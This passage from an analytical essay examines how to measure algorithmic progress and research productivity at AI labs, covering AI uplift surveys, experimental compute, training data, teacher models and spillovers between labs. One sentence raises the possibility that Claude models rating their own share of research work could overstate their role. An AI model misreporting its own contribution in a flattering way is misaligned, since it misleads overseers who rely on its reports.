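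Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put it at about 1.55 in April 2026, with low confidence. He argues that "four times as productive" can mean that AI is as useful as having everyone work four times as fast, that it is as useful as having four times as many staff (which is worth much less), or that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. Greenblatt believes that reasonably informed Anthropic employees who have thought about the question in detail would put the equivalent increase in everyone's working speed closer to 1.5 times than to 4.

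METR (2026) found similar faults in a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report. METR judged that the results provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the sample size, the granularity of the questions and the way Anthropic framed them.

The main reason to distrust self-reports is METR's early-2025 trial, which randomly assigned open-source developers' tasks to be done with or without AI. According to Kwa, the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but on average it made them about 20% slower. The trial is now a poor guide to the size of the uplift, because the tools were much weaker then and the developers had less experience with them. But it still shows how wrong people can be about their own speed, since the developers' estimates were too high by a factor of about 1.5. The same error would reduce Anthropic's figure from 4 to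 2.7, though there is no reason to expect the error to stay constant.

A METR survey of technical workers, published in May 2026, found self-reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, according to Cunningham and colleagues. METR has not been able to check such figures with a new trial because, Kwa reports, developers are now too eager to use AI. Those who refuse to work without AI are probably the ones who benefit most, so a trial limited to willing participants would tend to understate the uplift. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra instead infers uplift from the pace of AI progress, but using such an estimate to explain that pace would be circular.

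Anthropic has also tried counting the work that AI does. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes this as one of three measures that labs could publish. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

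By this measure, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, compared with less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none of it. The published description includes no human ratings to check these figures against, so any tendency of Claude models to overrate their own role would inflate the figures.

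Even an accurate share would be hard to turn into an amount of labour. Suppose AI took over tasks that used to take 26% of researchers' time, and needed no supervision. If every project still needed the same mix of work, researchers could complete 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as many projects. Supervision would reduce that gain, and AI help with the remaining work would increase it. The rise from under 1% to 26% is good evidence that AI's role grew quickly, but it does not mean that research labour grew 26-fold.

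### Whether to count AI as labour

An analyst who has measured AI's work still has to decide whether to count it as labour. Counting it makes the second residual smaller.

Suppose a lab spends $30 million a year on researchers, $69 million on experimental compute and $1 million on inference compute for research. Over a year it increases inference spending to $11 million, with prices and all other spending unchanged. Its models gain 15 ECI points, and AI makes every researcher 2.83 times as productive. With a labour weight of 0.3 and no loss from duplicated work, A grows 37% faster than before. The table shows how the growth accounting changes with the definition of research effort.

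| What counts as research effort | Rise in research effort | Change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and experimental compute | 0% | +37% |
| Researchers, experimental compute and inference compute | 10% | +24% |
| As above, with inference adjusted for capability (γ = 0.15) | 20% | +14% |
| As above, with γ = 0.3 | 32% | +4% |
| Researchers multiplied by their uplift, and experimental compute | 37% | 0% |

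In the first row, all the extra progress looks like better research, while in the last row all of it comes from more labour. In the middle rows, part of the gain stays in the residual because researchers benefited more from AI than the lab's spending on it would suggest. Multiplying researchers by their uplift and also adding inference compute as a separate input would count the same AI work twice.

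Whether to count AI's work as research labour depends on the question. To find out whether new improvements are becoming harder to discover, an analyst has to count it, because otherwise a growing supply of AI labour could hide a decline in research productivity. To find out how much AI has sped up research, the analyst can calculate research effort with and without AI and compare the two. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses the second question for a single company.

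## Inputs that are left out or measured wrongly

An account of research effort that omits AI's work, or any other growing input, overstates research productivity. *The Explanation of Productivity Change* (1967), by Dale Jorgenson and Zvi Griliches, argued that most of the American residual had arisen this way. In conventional data for the private economy from 1945 to 1965, output grew 3.49% a year and inputs 1.83%, so inputs explained 52% of growth. Jorgenson and Griliches corrected the price indices for investment goods, weighted different kinds of capital and labour by what each earned, and adjusted for how intensively firms used their machines. These changes raised input growth to 3.47% and output growth to 3.59%, leaving a residual of about 0.1% a year.

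Edward Denison replied to Jorgenson and Griliches in 1969. His strongest objection was to their adjustment for how heavily machines were used. They had taken the trend in factory motors' electricity use relative to capacity and applied it to capital throughout the economy. In 1972 they accepted that this adjustment was too large, and their revised residual was well above zero. Their weighting of different kinds of labour and capital lasted better, and statistical agencies now routinely do something similar.

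### The size of the error

For any one input,

measured residual = true residual + elasticity × (true growth of the input − measured growth)

If an analyst omits an input, the residual is too high by the input's elasticity times its growth. If the analyst understates the input's growth, the residual is too high by the elasticity times the shortfall. Overstating the input's growth makes the residual too low.

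In the capability account, effective compute is A × T, so an error in the log growth of T causes an equal and opposite error in the log growth of A. An omitted input's elasticity is its effect on the index divided by k. Omitting test-time compute, for example, could account for half of the baseline's 0.80 log growth in A. In the research account, the elasticities are spending shares, so omitting an input that takes 10% of research spending and triples every year adds 0.1 × 1.10, or 0.11, to the measured log growth of research productivity.

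The formula uses only growth rates, so missing half of an input every year causes no error in the residual. An error arises when the missing fraction changes. If an analyst misses a tenth of the input one year and half of it the next, the input's measured log growth is 0.59 too low.

Errors in A also affect research productivity. If omitting an input doubles the measured log growth of A every year, research productivity looks twice as high as it is, but its measured percentage decline is still correct. The measured decline is wrong only if the factor by which A's growth is overstated changes over time.

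### Experimental compute

Most research compute goes to runs that never become a released model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to final training runs. Denain and Wu extended the comparison to two Chinese developers. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives measured figures for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI.

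| Developer | Spending or models covered | Final training's share | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | 9.6% | Spending |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | 12.3% | Spending |
| Allen Institute for AI | Olmo 3 | 17.8% | GPU-hours |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | 22.6% | Spending |

MiniMax's figure is uncertain because about 40% of its estimated final training cost comes from one video model, and Denain and Wu's 90% interval for that model's cost runs from $5 million to $51 million. Without the company's video models, the share would be about 12%.

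Shares of spending also differ from shares of operations, because chips spend more time waiting during research than during final training runs. If chips reach 25% of their peak speed in final runs and 15% in research, the final runs that made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending made up 15% of its operations. Lower utilisation in research therefore makes the gap between research and final training smaller in operations than in spending, although Morrison and colleagues write that it would make the gap even larger.

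Experimental compute probably has the largest weight of any input in estimates of research productivity, so leaving it out matters there. Leaving it out does not directly affect an estimate of A, because it is not an input to the capability account. Some analysts use training compute as a proxy for experimental compute, which works only while the ratio between the two stays constant.

At the Allen Institute, the ratio of experimental compute to final training compute rose from about 1 to 4.6, as development's share of total compute grew from about half for an earlier set of models to 82% for Olmo 3. An analyst who assumed a constant ratio would understate the log growth of experimental compute by 1.53 and, with a weight of 0.7 on that input, overstate research productivity by a factor of 2.9.

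The opposite mistake is to include all research compute in T. Total compute per unit of final training compute rose 2.8-fold between the two sets of models, so the log growth of A would be 1.03 too low, which is more than the baseline's 0.80.

The earlier figure covers a simpler process, mostly pretraining, and Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to the stages added since. Development took 68.5% of the compute for Olmo 3's pretraining but more than 91% in every post-training stage, where developers tried many candidates before a short final run. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) finds similar variation within Moshi, a speech model, where final training took a much larger share of the compute for the language model, the most standard component, than for the others. Failed runs accounted for only about a tenth of development compute. A lab that takes on less familiar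 work will probably need more experiments for each final run, so there is little reason to expect a stable ratio of development to final-training compute.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines individual discoveries instead of whole companies. Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each. Among innovations that needed significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. Counting only researchers as inputs would leave out this growth and understate how fast research productivity is falling.

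Anthropic has published a partial split of its research compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research and development took about 12% of the company's research compute between 13 and 20 July, and safety work about 6%. The figures came out two days after Cunningham and colleagues reported finding no data on research inference compute at any lab. If compute makes up 70% of research spending, AI-driven work would have a weight of about 8%. But the 12% may include experiments that AI agents launch, which belong under experimental compute, and a growth rate can't be calculated from a single week of data.

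### Post-training compute

The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token covers only the main phase of training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended counting this phase alone, because scaling laws describe it and because regulators would otherwise have to remeasure a model after every round of fine-tuning. Leaving out post-training hardly affected the residual while post-training used a small share of total training compute.

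Olmo 3 shows how reasoning models increased the share of compute used in post-training. The larger model took about 1.12 million GPU-hours before its two versions diverged. The instruction-following version then needed another 7,000 and the reasoning version another 97,000. An analyst who ignored post-training would miss less than 1% of the instruction-following version's compute and 8% of the reasoning version's. Moving from the first version to the second would therefore add only about 0.08 to the measured log growth of A.

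Leading companies may have gone much further. Suppose a lab raises post-training compute from 2% to 100% of its pretraining compute in a year. Counting only pretraining would understate the log growth of T by 0.67, so uncounted compute would account for most of the baseline's 0.80. Labs publish too little to show whether anything like this has happened.

The same omission complicates comparisons between companies. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson apply the six-operations formula to 809 models. They find that shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, and that developers differed widely, with Microsoft getting 61 times as much from its training compute as small developers did. The paper's "secret sauce" includes fine-tuning, high-quality datasets and teacher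 models as well as engineering skill. Some of Microsoft's advantage could therefore come from inputs that the formula leaves out.

Adding post-training operations to T only partly solves the problem. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that different training techniques turn compute into capability at different rates. If an operation spent on reasoning training raises the index more than one spent on pretraining, a simple sum underweights it, and the rest of its effect still appears as growth in A.

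### Precision and utilisation

When a model's size is undisclosed, analysts can estimate its training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the fraction of that speed achieved. The peak speed depends on numerical precision, which is the number of bits used to store each number. For Nvidia's H800 chip, Denain and Wu use a peak of 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision and 1,513 trillion at 8-bit. If a lab switches to 8-bit training and an analyst keeps assuming 16-bit, the estimated log growth for that year is 0.43 too low for T and 0.43 too high for A.

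Even a correct count of operations may treat different operations as equivalent, because an 8-bit operation is less precise than a 16-bit one. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* adds that some newer chips have a different basic operation. FuriosaAI's RNGD chip, for example, is built around tensor contractions, a more general form of matrix multiplication that does more computation per unit of data.

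Operation counts can also miss improvements in memory and networking that make chips better at running AI agents. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. If one lab's chips followed the same pattern, counting operations would understate the log growth of its research inference compute by 0.57. If that compute has a weight of 8%, as Anthropic's figures suggest, this would overstate research productivity by only about 5%, but a larger weight would increase the error.

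Utilisation can count as an input or as an efficiency gain. If T is measured in operations, a lab that keeps its chips busier has used more input. If T is measured in chip-hours, the lab has used the same input more efficiently, and the gain goes into A. Either choice works if the analyst uses it consistently. An estimate that uses disclosed model sizes in one year and hardware in the next may mix the two measures.

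### Errors that lower the residual

Counting chips without checking how busy they are can overstate input growth. Jorgenson and Griliches tried to correct the opposite error, understated input growth. In reinforcement learning for Olmo 3, one group of chips generated answers while another updated the model. The second group was idle about 75% of the time, waiting for answers. If labs move towards this kind of training, their chip-hours may grow faster than the number of operations their chips perform.

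Suppose a lab triples its research chips while average utilisation falls from 20% to 15%. The lab then performs only 2.25 times as many operations. Counting chips overstates the log growth of experimental compute by 0.29. With a weight of 0.7 on compute, this makes estimated log growth in research productivity 0.20 too low. There is a case for counting the idle chips anyway, since the lab had to pay for them and the training method may make some waiting unavoidable.

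Resources that do little for research, such as sales staff and compute that serves customers, have a similar effect when they grow faster than research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If research's share of the total fell from 60% to 50%, research compute would grow 2.5-fold rather than threefold. Safety research does not affect the residual while it stays at 6% of research compute, but a lab that raised it to 20% would appear to have become less productive at improving its algorithms.

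Analysts can also count inputs too early. A lab pays for research months before it releases the model that benefits, so Denain and Wu compare each company's spending with the models it released one quarter later. The delay hardly matters when growth is steady. But suppose research effort has been tripling every year and starts to grow sixfold, and the lab releases models half a year after the research behind them. In the first year of faster growth, the research behind the released models grows for six months at the old pace and six at the new, for log growth of 1.44. Current research effort has log growth of 1.79, so using it makes research productivity look 29% lower than it is. From the second year on, both measures grow equally fast, so the gap stays the same size. It would close only if research growth slowed to threefold a year again, and research productivity would then appear to recover.

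### Data as a hidden input

The capability account has a term for compute but none for data, so gains from better data can be credited to algorithms. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that much of the growth usually credited to algorithms came from better training data. He points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3's training data included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions close to what benchmarks test.

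Labs pay for some of their training data. Millidge puts the yearly revenue of two suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, at about $1 billion each, and believes that most of it comes from large AI labs. The suppliers' work includes questions and example answers written by doctors and other experts. Labs also use simulated environments, such as copies of shopping websites, in which AI agents practise. Millidge thinks it plausible that spending on data grows three- to fourfold a year, like spending on compute, but says he lacks the figures to confirm this.

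Millidge bases his case mainly on his experience in the field. To test it, he proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, reports a small-scale version of this experiment. It combined model designs from 2019 to 2025 (GPT-2 through OLMo 2) with public text collections from the same years. Training runs used up to 10¹⁹ operations, and ten fairly easy benchmarks measured the results. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold.

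If the gains from data and model designs were independent, they would multiply to 44-fold. The article gives a combined gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Because the combined gain is smaller than the product, the split depends on which change is counted first, as it did for the LSTM and the Transformer. Data accounts for 92% of the log gain if it is counted first and 52% if the model designs are. Both shares are above half, which supports Millidge's view for small models.

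The experiment used small models, so the result may not hold for large ones. Small models have little room for low-quality text, so careful selection helps them more. Many improvements in model design made it possible to train on larger clusters without the run failing, and a small experiment doesn't measure this benefit. The benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, which favored some text collections over others. The experiment also left out synthetic data, expert-written answers and reinforcement learning, where the largest labs now spend much of their effort.

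Generating synthetic data takes compute that training figures leave out. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute used 4.9 million GPU-hours on a separate supercomputer, mostly to generate training data. Those chips are slower than the ones used for training, so the hours are not comparable, but Morrison and colleagues estimate carbon emissions of 675 tonnes for data generation and 647 tonnes for all the final training runs. If energy use is a fair guide, counting data generation as training compute would roughly double T. If an earlier model had used no synthetic data, leaving out this compute would add about 0.7 to the measured log growth of A.

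### Teacher models

Much synthetic data comes from a stronger model. As with other kinds of distillation, the student's T leaves out the teacher's training, which inflates A. This affects followers most. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic disclosed that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models. They suggest that such copying could explain why MiniMax needed relatively little experimental compute. The evidence is weak because their comparison includes only three companies.

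It is hard to decide how much of the teacher's compute to count as an input to the student. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token. If each of the 13 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens and the teacher used 200 billion parameters for each token, producing the answers took about 10²² operations. That is 1% of a student training run of 10²⁴ operations. If the teacher's own training took 10²⁶ operations, counting all of it would raise the student's T about 100-fold.

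The smaller charge suits a company that can buy access to a teacher, because it is close to what the company has to pay for. It would mislead a forecaster who wants to know how capability would grow if nobody trained larger models, since the teachers would then stop improving. Charging a teacher's whole training run to every student would count the same operations many times. A similar problem arises when leading labs train a large internal model and release only a smaller one that learned from it. The account should include the large model's training, but an estimate based on the released model's size omits it.

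A developer that can train on a stronger model's outputs needs other inputs too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that ideas and model outputs from rivals probably cannot make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. A follower still has to find out what works and then train its own model, while the leaders keep improving theirs.

### When better data is an input

Better data counts as an input if a lab has to pay for it again and as an efficiency gain if it does not. Once researchers invent a better filter for web pages, for example, the lab can apply it to any new collection at little cost. The filter therefore raises A, as a better training algorithm would, and the researchers' time counts as research effort.

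A set of expert-written medical questions is different because it covers particular skills. The lab can reuse it to give later models the same capability at no extra cost, but to improve further, it has to commission harder questions or cover another field. Some data also go out of date. For example, a website may change so much that the copy agents practise on no longer resembles it. The lab then has to pay again just to maintain the same capability, much as a factory replaces worn-out machines.

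An analyst can treat paid data consistently in two ways. The first is to make data an input to capability alongside T, subtract its contribution from A and leave its cost out of research effort. The second is to leave better data in A and count the cost of producing it as research. Epoch AI partly follows the second approach by defining software progress as a fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability, whether from better algorithms or better data.

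Mixing the two treatments of data biases the estimate of research productivity. If better data raises A but the analyst leaves its cost out of research effort, the estimate is too high. With data at 10% of research spending and growing 3.5-fold a year, the error is about 0.13 in logs. If the analyst subtracts data's contribution from A but still counts its cost as research, the estimate is too low.

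Separating repeated purchases is more useful for forecasts. Suppose A's log growth is 0.80 a year, with 0.30 coming from new data purchases, 0.20 from better filters and 0.30 from other methods. If the lab stopped buying data, A would keep its past gains but grow by only 0.50 a year, even if research on filters and other methods continued at the same pace.

The growth from filters could run out too. Most of the text collections in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and there is a limit to how much better selection from the same pages can help. The article cites Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could do much of the work of improving filters, because they can test a filter by training a model on the text it selects. That would speed up the search for better selections but wouldn't add any new pages.

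## Accounts for one lab and for the whole industry

Many of the filters that labs use to select training text are public. A lab that adopts one gets better data without paying for the research behind it, so the gain appears in the lab's accounts as productivity. In accounts for the whole industry, the same research counts as an input, because someone in the industry paid for it.

Economists call such a gain a spillover. Spillovers come from rivals' papers, open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download), and recruits who learned their methods at another lab.

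### Own research and the common pool

Griliches (1998), in *The Search for R&D Spillovers*, gives a simple model. For one firm,

output = B × X^(1−a) × S^a × P^m

where X is the firm's ordinary inputs, S is the stock of knowledge from its own research, P is the pool of all firms' research and B is a constant. The firm pays for X and S but not for P. An analyst who leaves out P therefore makes the firm's residual too high by m times the growth of the pool, as with any omitted input.

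If all firms face the same prices, they choose the same ratio of S to X. Since P is the sum of every firm's S, adding up the firms gives

industry output = B × X^(1−a) × S^(a+m)

where X and S are now industry totals. The elasticity of research is a for one firm and a + m for the industry. Including all the research in the industry's accounts is therefore not enough. Spending shares reveal only what research is worth to the firm that pays for it, which is a, and an analyst who uses them as weights leaves the spillover in the industry's residual too.

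The choice between the two accounts matters most when a lab's research grows at a different pace from everyone else's. Suppose a lab doubles its research effort in a year, the pool triples, and the pool's elasticity is 0.5. If A keeps growing at the same rate, research productivity falls by half in the lab's own accounts, but by 71% when the pool is counted as an input. The lab's own accounts understate how quickly ideas are getting harder to find, because growth in other labs' research offsets part of the decline.

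Griliches illustrates how large spillovers could be in a national economy where output per worker grows 3% a year. Capital contributes 0.9 points, firms' own research 0.4 and spillovers 1.0, which leaves 0.7 unexplained. By these figures, own research and spillovers together account for two thirds of TFP growth, though Griliches puts the share at about three quarters. He took the spillover estimate from the top of the published range and warned that the published results may be biased upwards. Industry-level studies also did not consistently find higher research elasticities than firm-level studies, although the model predicts that they should.

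Firms don't draw equally on all research, so Griliches also describes a pool that gives each firm's research less weight the further its technology is from the user's. A secretive lab's research would have a low weight for its rivals. He separates true spillovers from inputs that a buyer gets for less than their full value, such as a better computer at the old price. Knowledge that recruits bring from a rival falls between the two. If a lab pays extra for it, the extra pay is a labour cost, and only the knowledge's value above that pay is a spillover.

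### Shared knowledge and lost sales

A rival's research can also hurt a firm by taking its customers. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated this harm from the benefit of technology spillovers by measuring how close American firms were in technology and in the products they sold. A firm should gain from the research of firms with similar technology but different products, and lose from the research of firms with similar products but different technology. They used changes in tax incentives for research to isolate cause and effect. They found that the benefit outweighed the harm, and that the return to society was at least twice the return to the firm doing the research.

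In *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019) extended the data to 2015 and raised the number of firms from 705 to 1,985. They estimated the return at 58% for society and 14% for the firm. The table shows the percentage change in a firm's market value and productivity when each kind of research increases by 1%.

| Research that increases by 1% | Market value | Productivity |
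|---|---|---|
| Firms with similar technology | +0.32% | +0.24% |
| Firms with similar products | −0.09% | no clear effect |
| The firm's own | not comparable | +0.015% |

The pool of research by technologically similar firms was on average 94 times as large as a firm's own stock, so 1% of the pool is a much larger sum than 1% of the firm's stock. A dollar of a firm's own research raised its output about six times as much as a dollar of research in the pool.

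Lost sales matter to an AI growth account only if it measures output in revenue. A lab that doubles its revenue by taking a rival's customers adds little to the industry's total. If the account measures capability, only the knowledge spillover matters, because one lab's better model does not lower another's test scores. These studies' estimates of that spillover can't simply be applied to AI labs, because the studies measured technological distance with patents, which are a poor guide to how close two labs are when both keep their methods secret.

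### When only the best model counts

Griliches's model sums both inputs and outputs across firms. In frontier AI, research spending also adds up across labs, but the usual measure of capability tracks only the best single model.

Suppose two labs start with A equal to 1 and the same training compute. Each uses one unit of research effort and finds a method that doubles A.

| What the labs find | A at each lab | Log growth per unit of effort, in one lab's accounts | Log growth per unit of effort, in the industry's accounts |
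|---|---|---|---|
| The same method | 2 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Different methods, kept secret | 2 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Different methods that work together, both published | 4 | 1.39 | 0.69 |

When the labs find the same method, the frontier moves as far as it would if one of them had done nothing. It moves the same distance when they make different discoveries and keep them secret, so data on the best models can't separate duplicated research from hidden research. If the labs later published their secret methods, A would double again without any new research, and the industry's productivity would appear to jump. If they published immediately, each lab would record growth of 1.39 from one unit of its own effort, with half of that growth coming from its rival's research.

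Adding labs has a similar effect. If four labs instead of two each found the same method, the industry's research productivity would halve again, to 0.17, although no lab had become worse at research. Parallel work still has some value because its results are uncertain. If each lab's log gain averages 0.69 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the best of five independent labs will average about 0.93, so five times the research produces a third more progress at the frontier.

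The measure of training compute also affects the result. The baseline compares the best model with that model's own compute, which gives a log growth rate of 0.80 for A. Suppose the number of labs doubles while each lab's training compute grows 4.5-fold. An analyst who used the industry's total, which grows ninefold, would find log growth in A of only 0.11. The choice of models matters too. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is lower when it includes other labs' models.

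Several labs reach nearly the same capability separately. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that the ten best models of late 2025 were within about 0.2 ability units of one another. The frontier was rising 0.55 units a year, so that gap equals about four months of progress. The gap could be this small because labs duplicate each other's research, because ideas spread quickly, or both.

Publication would reduce duplication, but it might also change how much research labs do. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) models innovation races and predicts that disclosure can speed up the frontier, because people who can see the best solution can make small improvements to it, while everyone else has to overtake it in one leap. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models labs' incentives. If every lab publishes immediately, each discovery moves all of them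 forward together, so research falls because no lab can gain a lead by spending more. Publishing after a delay restores part of the lead and part of the incentive. The two-lab example leaves out this incentive effect because it holds research effort fixed.

### Splitting progress into shared and private parts

The most detailed attempt to separate what all developers gained from what each kept to itself is the February 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues. Their 809 language models date from October 2022 to March 2025 and exclude reasoning models, because they had no data on the compute those models use while answering. The capability measure is MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, corrected for random guessing. They fitted

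log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%. The period effect captures progress common to all developers, and the developer effect captures a company's lasting advantage. The remainder belongs to the individual model. Any of these can be converted into compute with

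compute factor = 10^(effect ÷ 0.79)

The last of the three periods began in July 2024. Its period effect is 0.69 relative to the first, which gives the 7.5-fold shared gain. The midpoints of the first and last periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the gain is roughly 3.5-fold per year, close to several published estimates of A.

Shared progress was less steady than a yearly rate implies. The effect had already reached 0.70 in the middle period, so the regression shows no further shared progress after mid-2024, although the standard errors are too large to rule it out. The shared gain also depends on the sample. Applying the conversion to the regressions on major developers alone gives a gain of 2.2-fold for all 122 of their models, 1.7-fold for the smaller half and 51-fold for the larger half.

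Mertens and colleagues then explain the rise in the best score and the fall in the compute needed to score 15%. Contributions are in log-odds and may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Source of change | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
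| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The best score rose from 30% to 85% while compute grew almost 5,000-fold. The compute used to reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold, and shared progress and developers' advantages made up for the reduction in about equal parts. Mertens and colleagues conclude that scale drives progress at the frontier, while better methods mainly produce cheaper models.

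Their headline figure, that compute explains 80–90% of frontier performance, describes the level of a model's score rather than growth between models. Compute's share of the score rises from 77% for Llama 2 70B to 88% for GPT-4.5. Compute accounts for more than the entire gain between those two models, and a poor result specific to GPT-4.5 offsets the excess.

That poor result may come from an error in the compute figure. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's training compute, and the study relies on an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, a later model, is an eighth of that, though it is also speculative. If the estimate for GPT-4.5 is ten times too high, compute's contribution falls from 2.9 to 2.1 and the model's own effect rises from −1.3 to −0.5. An inefficient training run would produce the same pattern as an overestimate of compute.

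As a check, Mertens and colleagues dropped the models with compute figures from that source and used DeepSeek-V3 as the final frontier model. Compute then contributes 1.5. The two models' scores imply a total gain of 1.8, so compute's share would be around 80%. But the paper reports a total of 2.5, and its listed contributions add up to only 1.2, so the percentage is unreliable. The check still supports a large role for compute.

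A constant developer effect also adds nothing to that developer's growth. A developer that always gets ten times as much from its compute as others do has a higher A, but its A grows only as fast as shared progress. In this model, a developer effect raises the frontier only when the lead passes to a more efficient developer, as it did from Meta to OpenAI.

### What a developer's advantage contains

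Relative to small developers, the estimated compute factor is 2.3 for DeepSeek, about 10 for OpenAI and about 61 for both Microsoft and Nvidia. The standard error for OpenAI's estimate implies a 95% interval from about 0.2 to more than 500, so the regression can't establish whether OpenAI was more efficient than small developers.

The ranking is also unstable. Nvidia comes first when all models are included, but last in the regression on major developers' larger models, behind Meta by a factor of more than 20,000. That gap is too large to reflect a real difference in training methods. It more likely arises because the sample of 61 models includes very few from Nvidia.

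Some of the advantage comes from teacher models. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by pruning a model with 15 billion parameters and retraining the smaller model on the original's outputs. The study's compute figure for Minitron covers only the retraining, since it is enough to train 4 billion parameters on only about 100 billion tokens. Training the parent model on 8 trillion tokens took nearly six times as much compute as training Flan-UL2. If the parent's training counts, the compute behind a score of 15% did not fall from Flan-UL2 to Minitron.

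Microsoft likewise trained its small Phi models heavily on text written by OpenAI's models. The saving from such training is uncertain, but Epoch AI guesses that it is several-fold across a broad range of tests. It treats the sixfold saving in training tokens reported for Olmo 3 as an upper limit for that model. If a sixfold saving in compute applied to Microsoft, its factor would fall from 61 to about 10.

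Developers may also train for particular tests. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis on MATH Level 5, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the shared gain rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold. The spread between individual models grew much more. Among major developers' models, one at the 90th percentile of efficiency gets 41 times as much from its compute on MMLU-Pro as one at the 10th percentile, after removing differences between companies and periods. The ratio is 186 on MATH Level 5. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers targeted mathematics.

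Secret methods alone do not easily explain the 41-fold spread within companies, since a company can use the same methods in all its models. Specialisation, fine-tuning and errors in the compute figures could all contribute, as could methods a company discovered partway through the period.

### How fast ideas leak

DeepSeek-V3 provides direct evidence on borrowed methods. DeepSeek had developed only five of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for the model. Developers tend to cite their own work, so this count may overstate DeepSeek's share. DeepSeek's accounts include the cost of developing those five, but only the cost of testing and adapting the other 12.

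Other labs can also reproduce a result that its developer has not fully explained. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's release of o1.

Researchers carry ideas when they change jobs, and much of what they learn can legally move with them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that American trade secret law does not cover an employee's general knowledge and skill. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) finds productivity gains at companies that hire AI staff from other firms. The gains are larger when the previous employer had few layers of management and experimented a lot, which the study attributes to the broader experience workers gain there. The study covers firms in general, so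 it does not measure leakage between frontier labs.

Comparing two models suggests how much a follower can gain. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, almost six months after GPT-5. Epoch AI gives it an ECI of 148.2, against 150.0 for GPT-5, and estimates that it used about an eleventh as much training compute. With a slope of 6.5, this implies that Moonshot's A was about nine times what OpenAI's had been six months earlier. Moonshot's own accounts would count this gain as efficiency, whatever its source. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training on Claude's outputs, so part of the gain may come from Claude. The size of the gain is also uncertain because the compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative.

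The leading labs now publish little of the research behind their best models. If secrecy had slowed the spread of ideas, open-weight models would probably have fallen further behind, but the available figures don't clearly show this. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 ECI points since January 2026. Its April review described the lag as roughly constant. Shayne Longpre, an MIT researcher, told Fast Company Middle East that the gap was three to six months and shrinking. *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* takes the small gap as a sign that AI companies have few important secrets.

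A stable gap is weak evidence about leakage, however, because followers also do research of their own. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower's progress as

follower's progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

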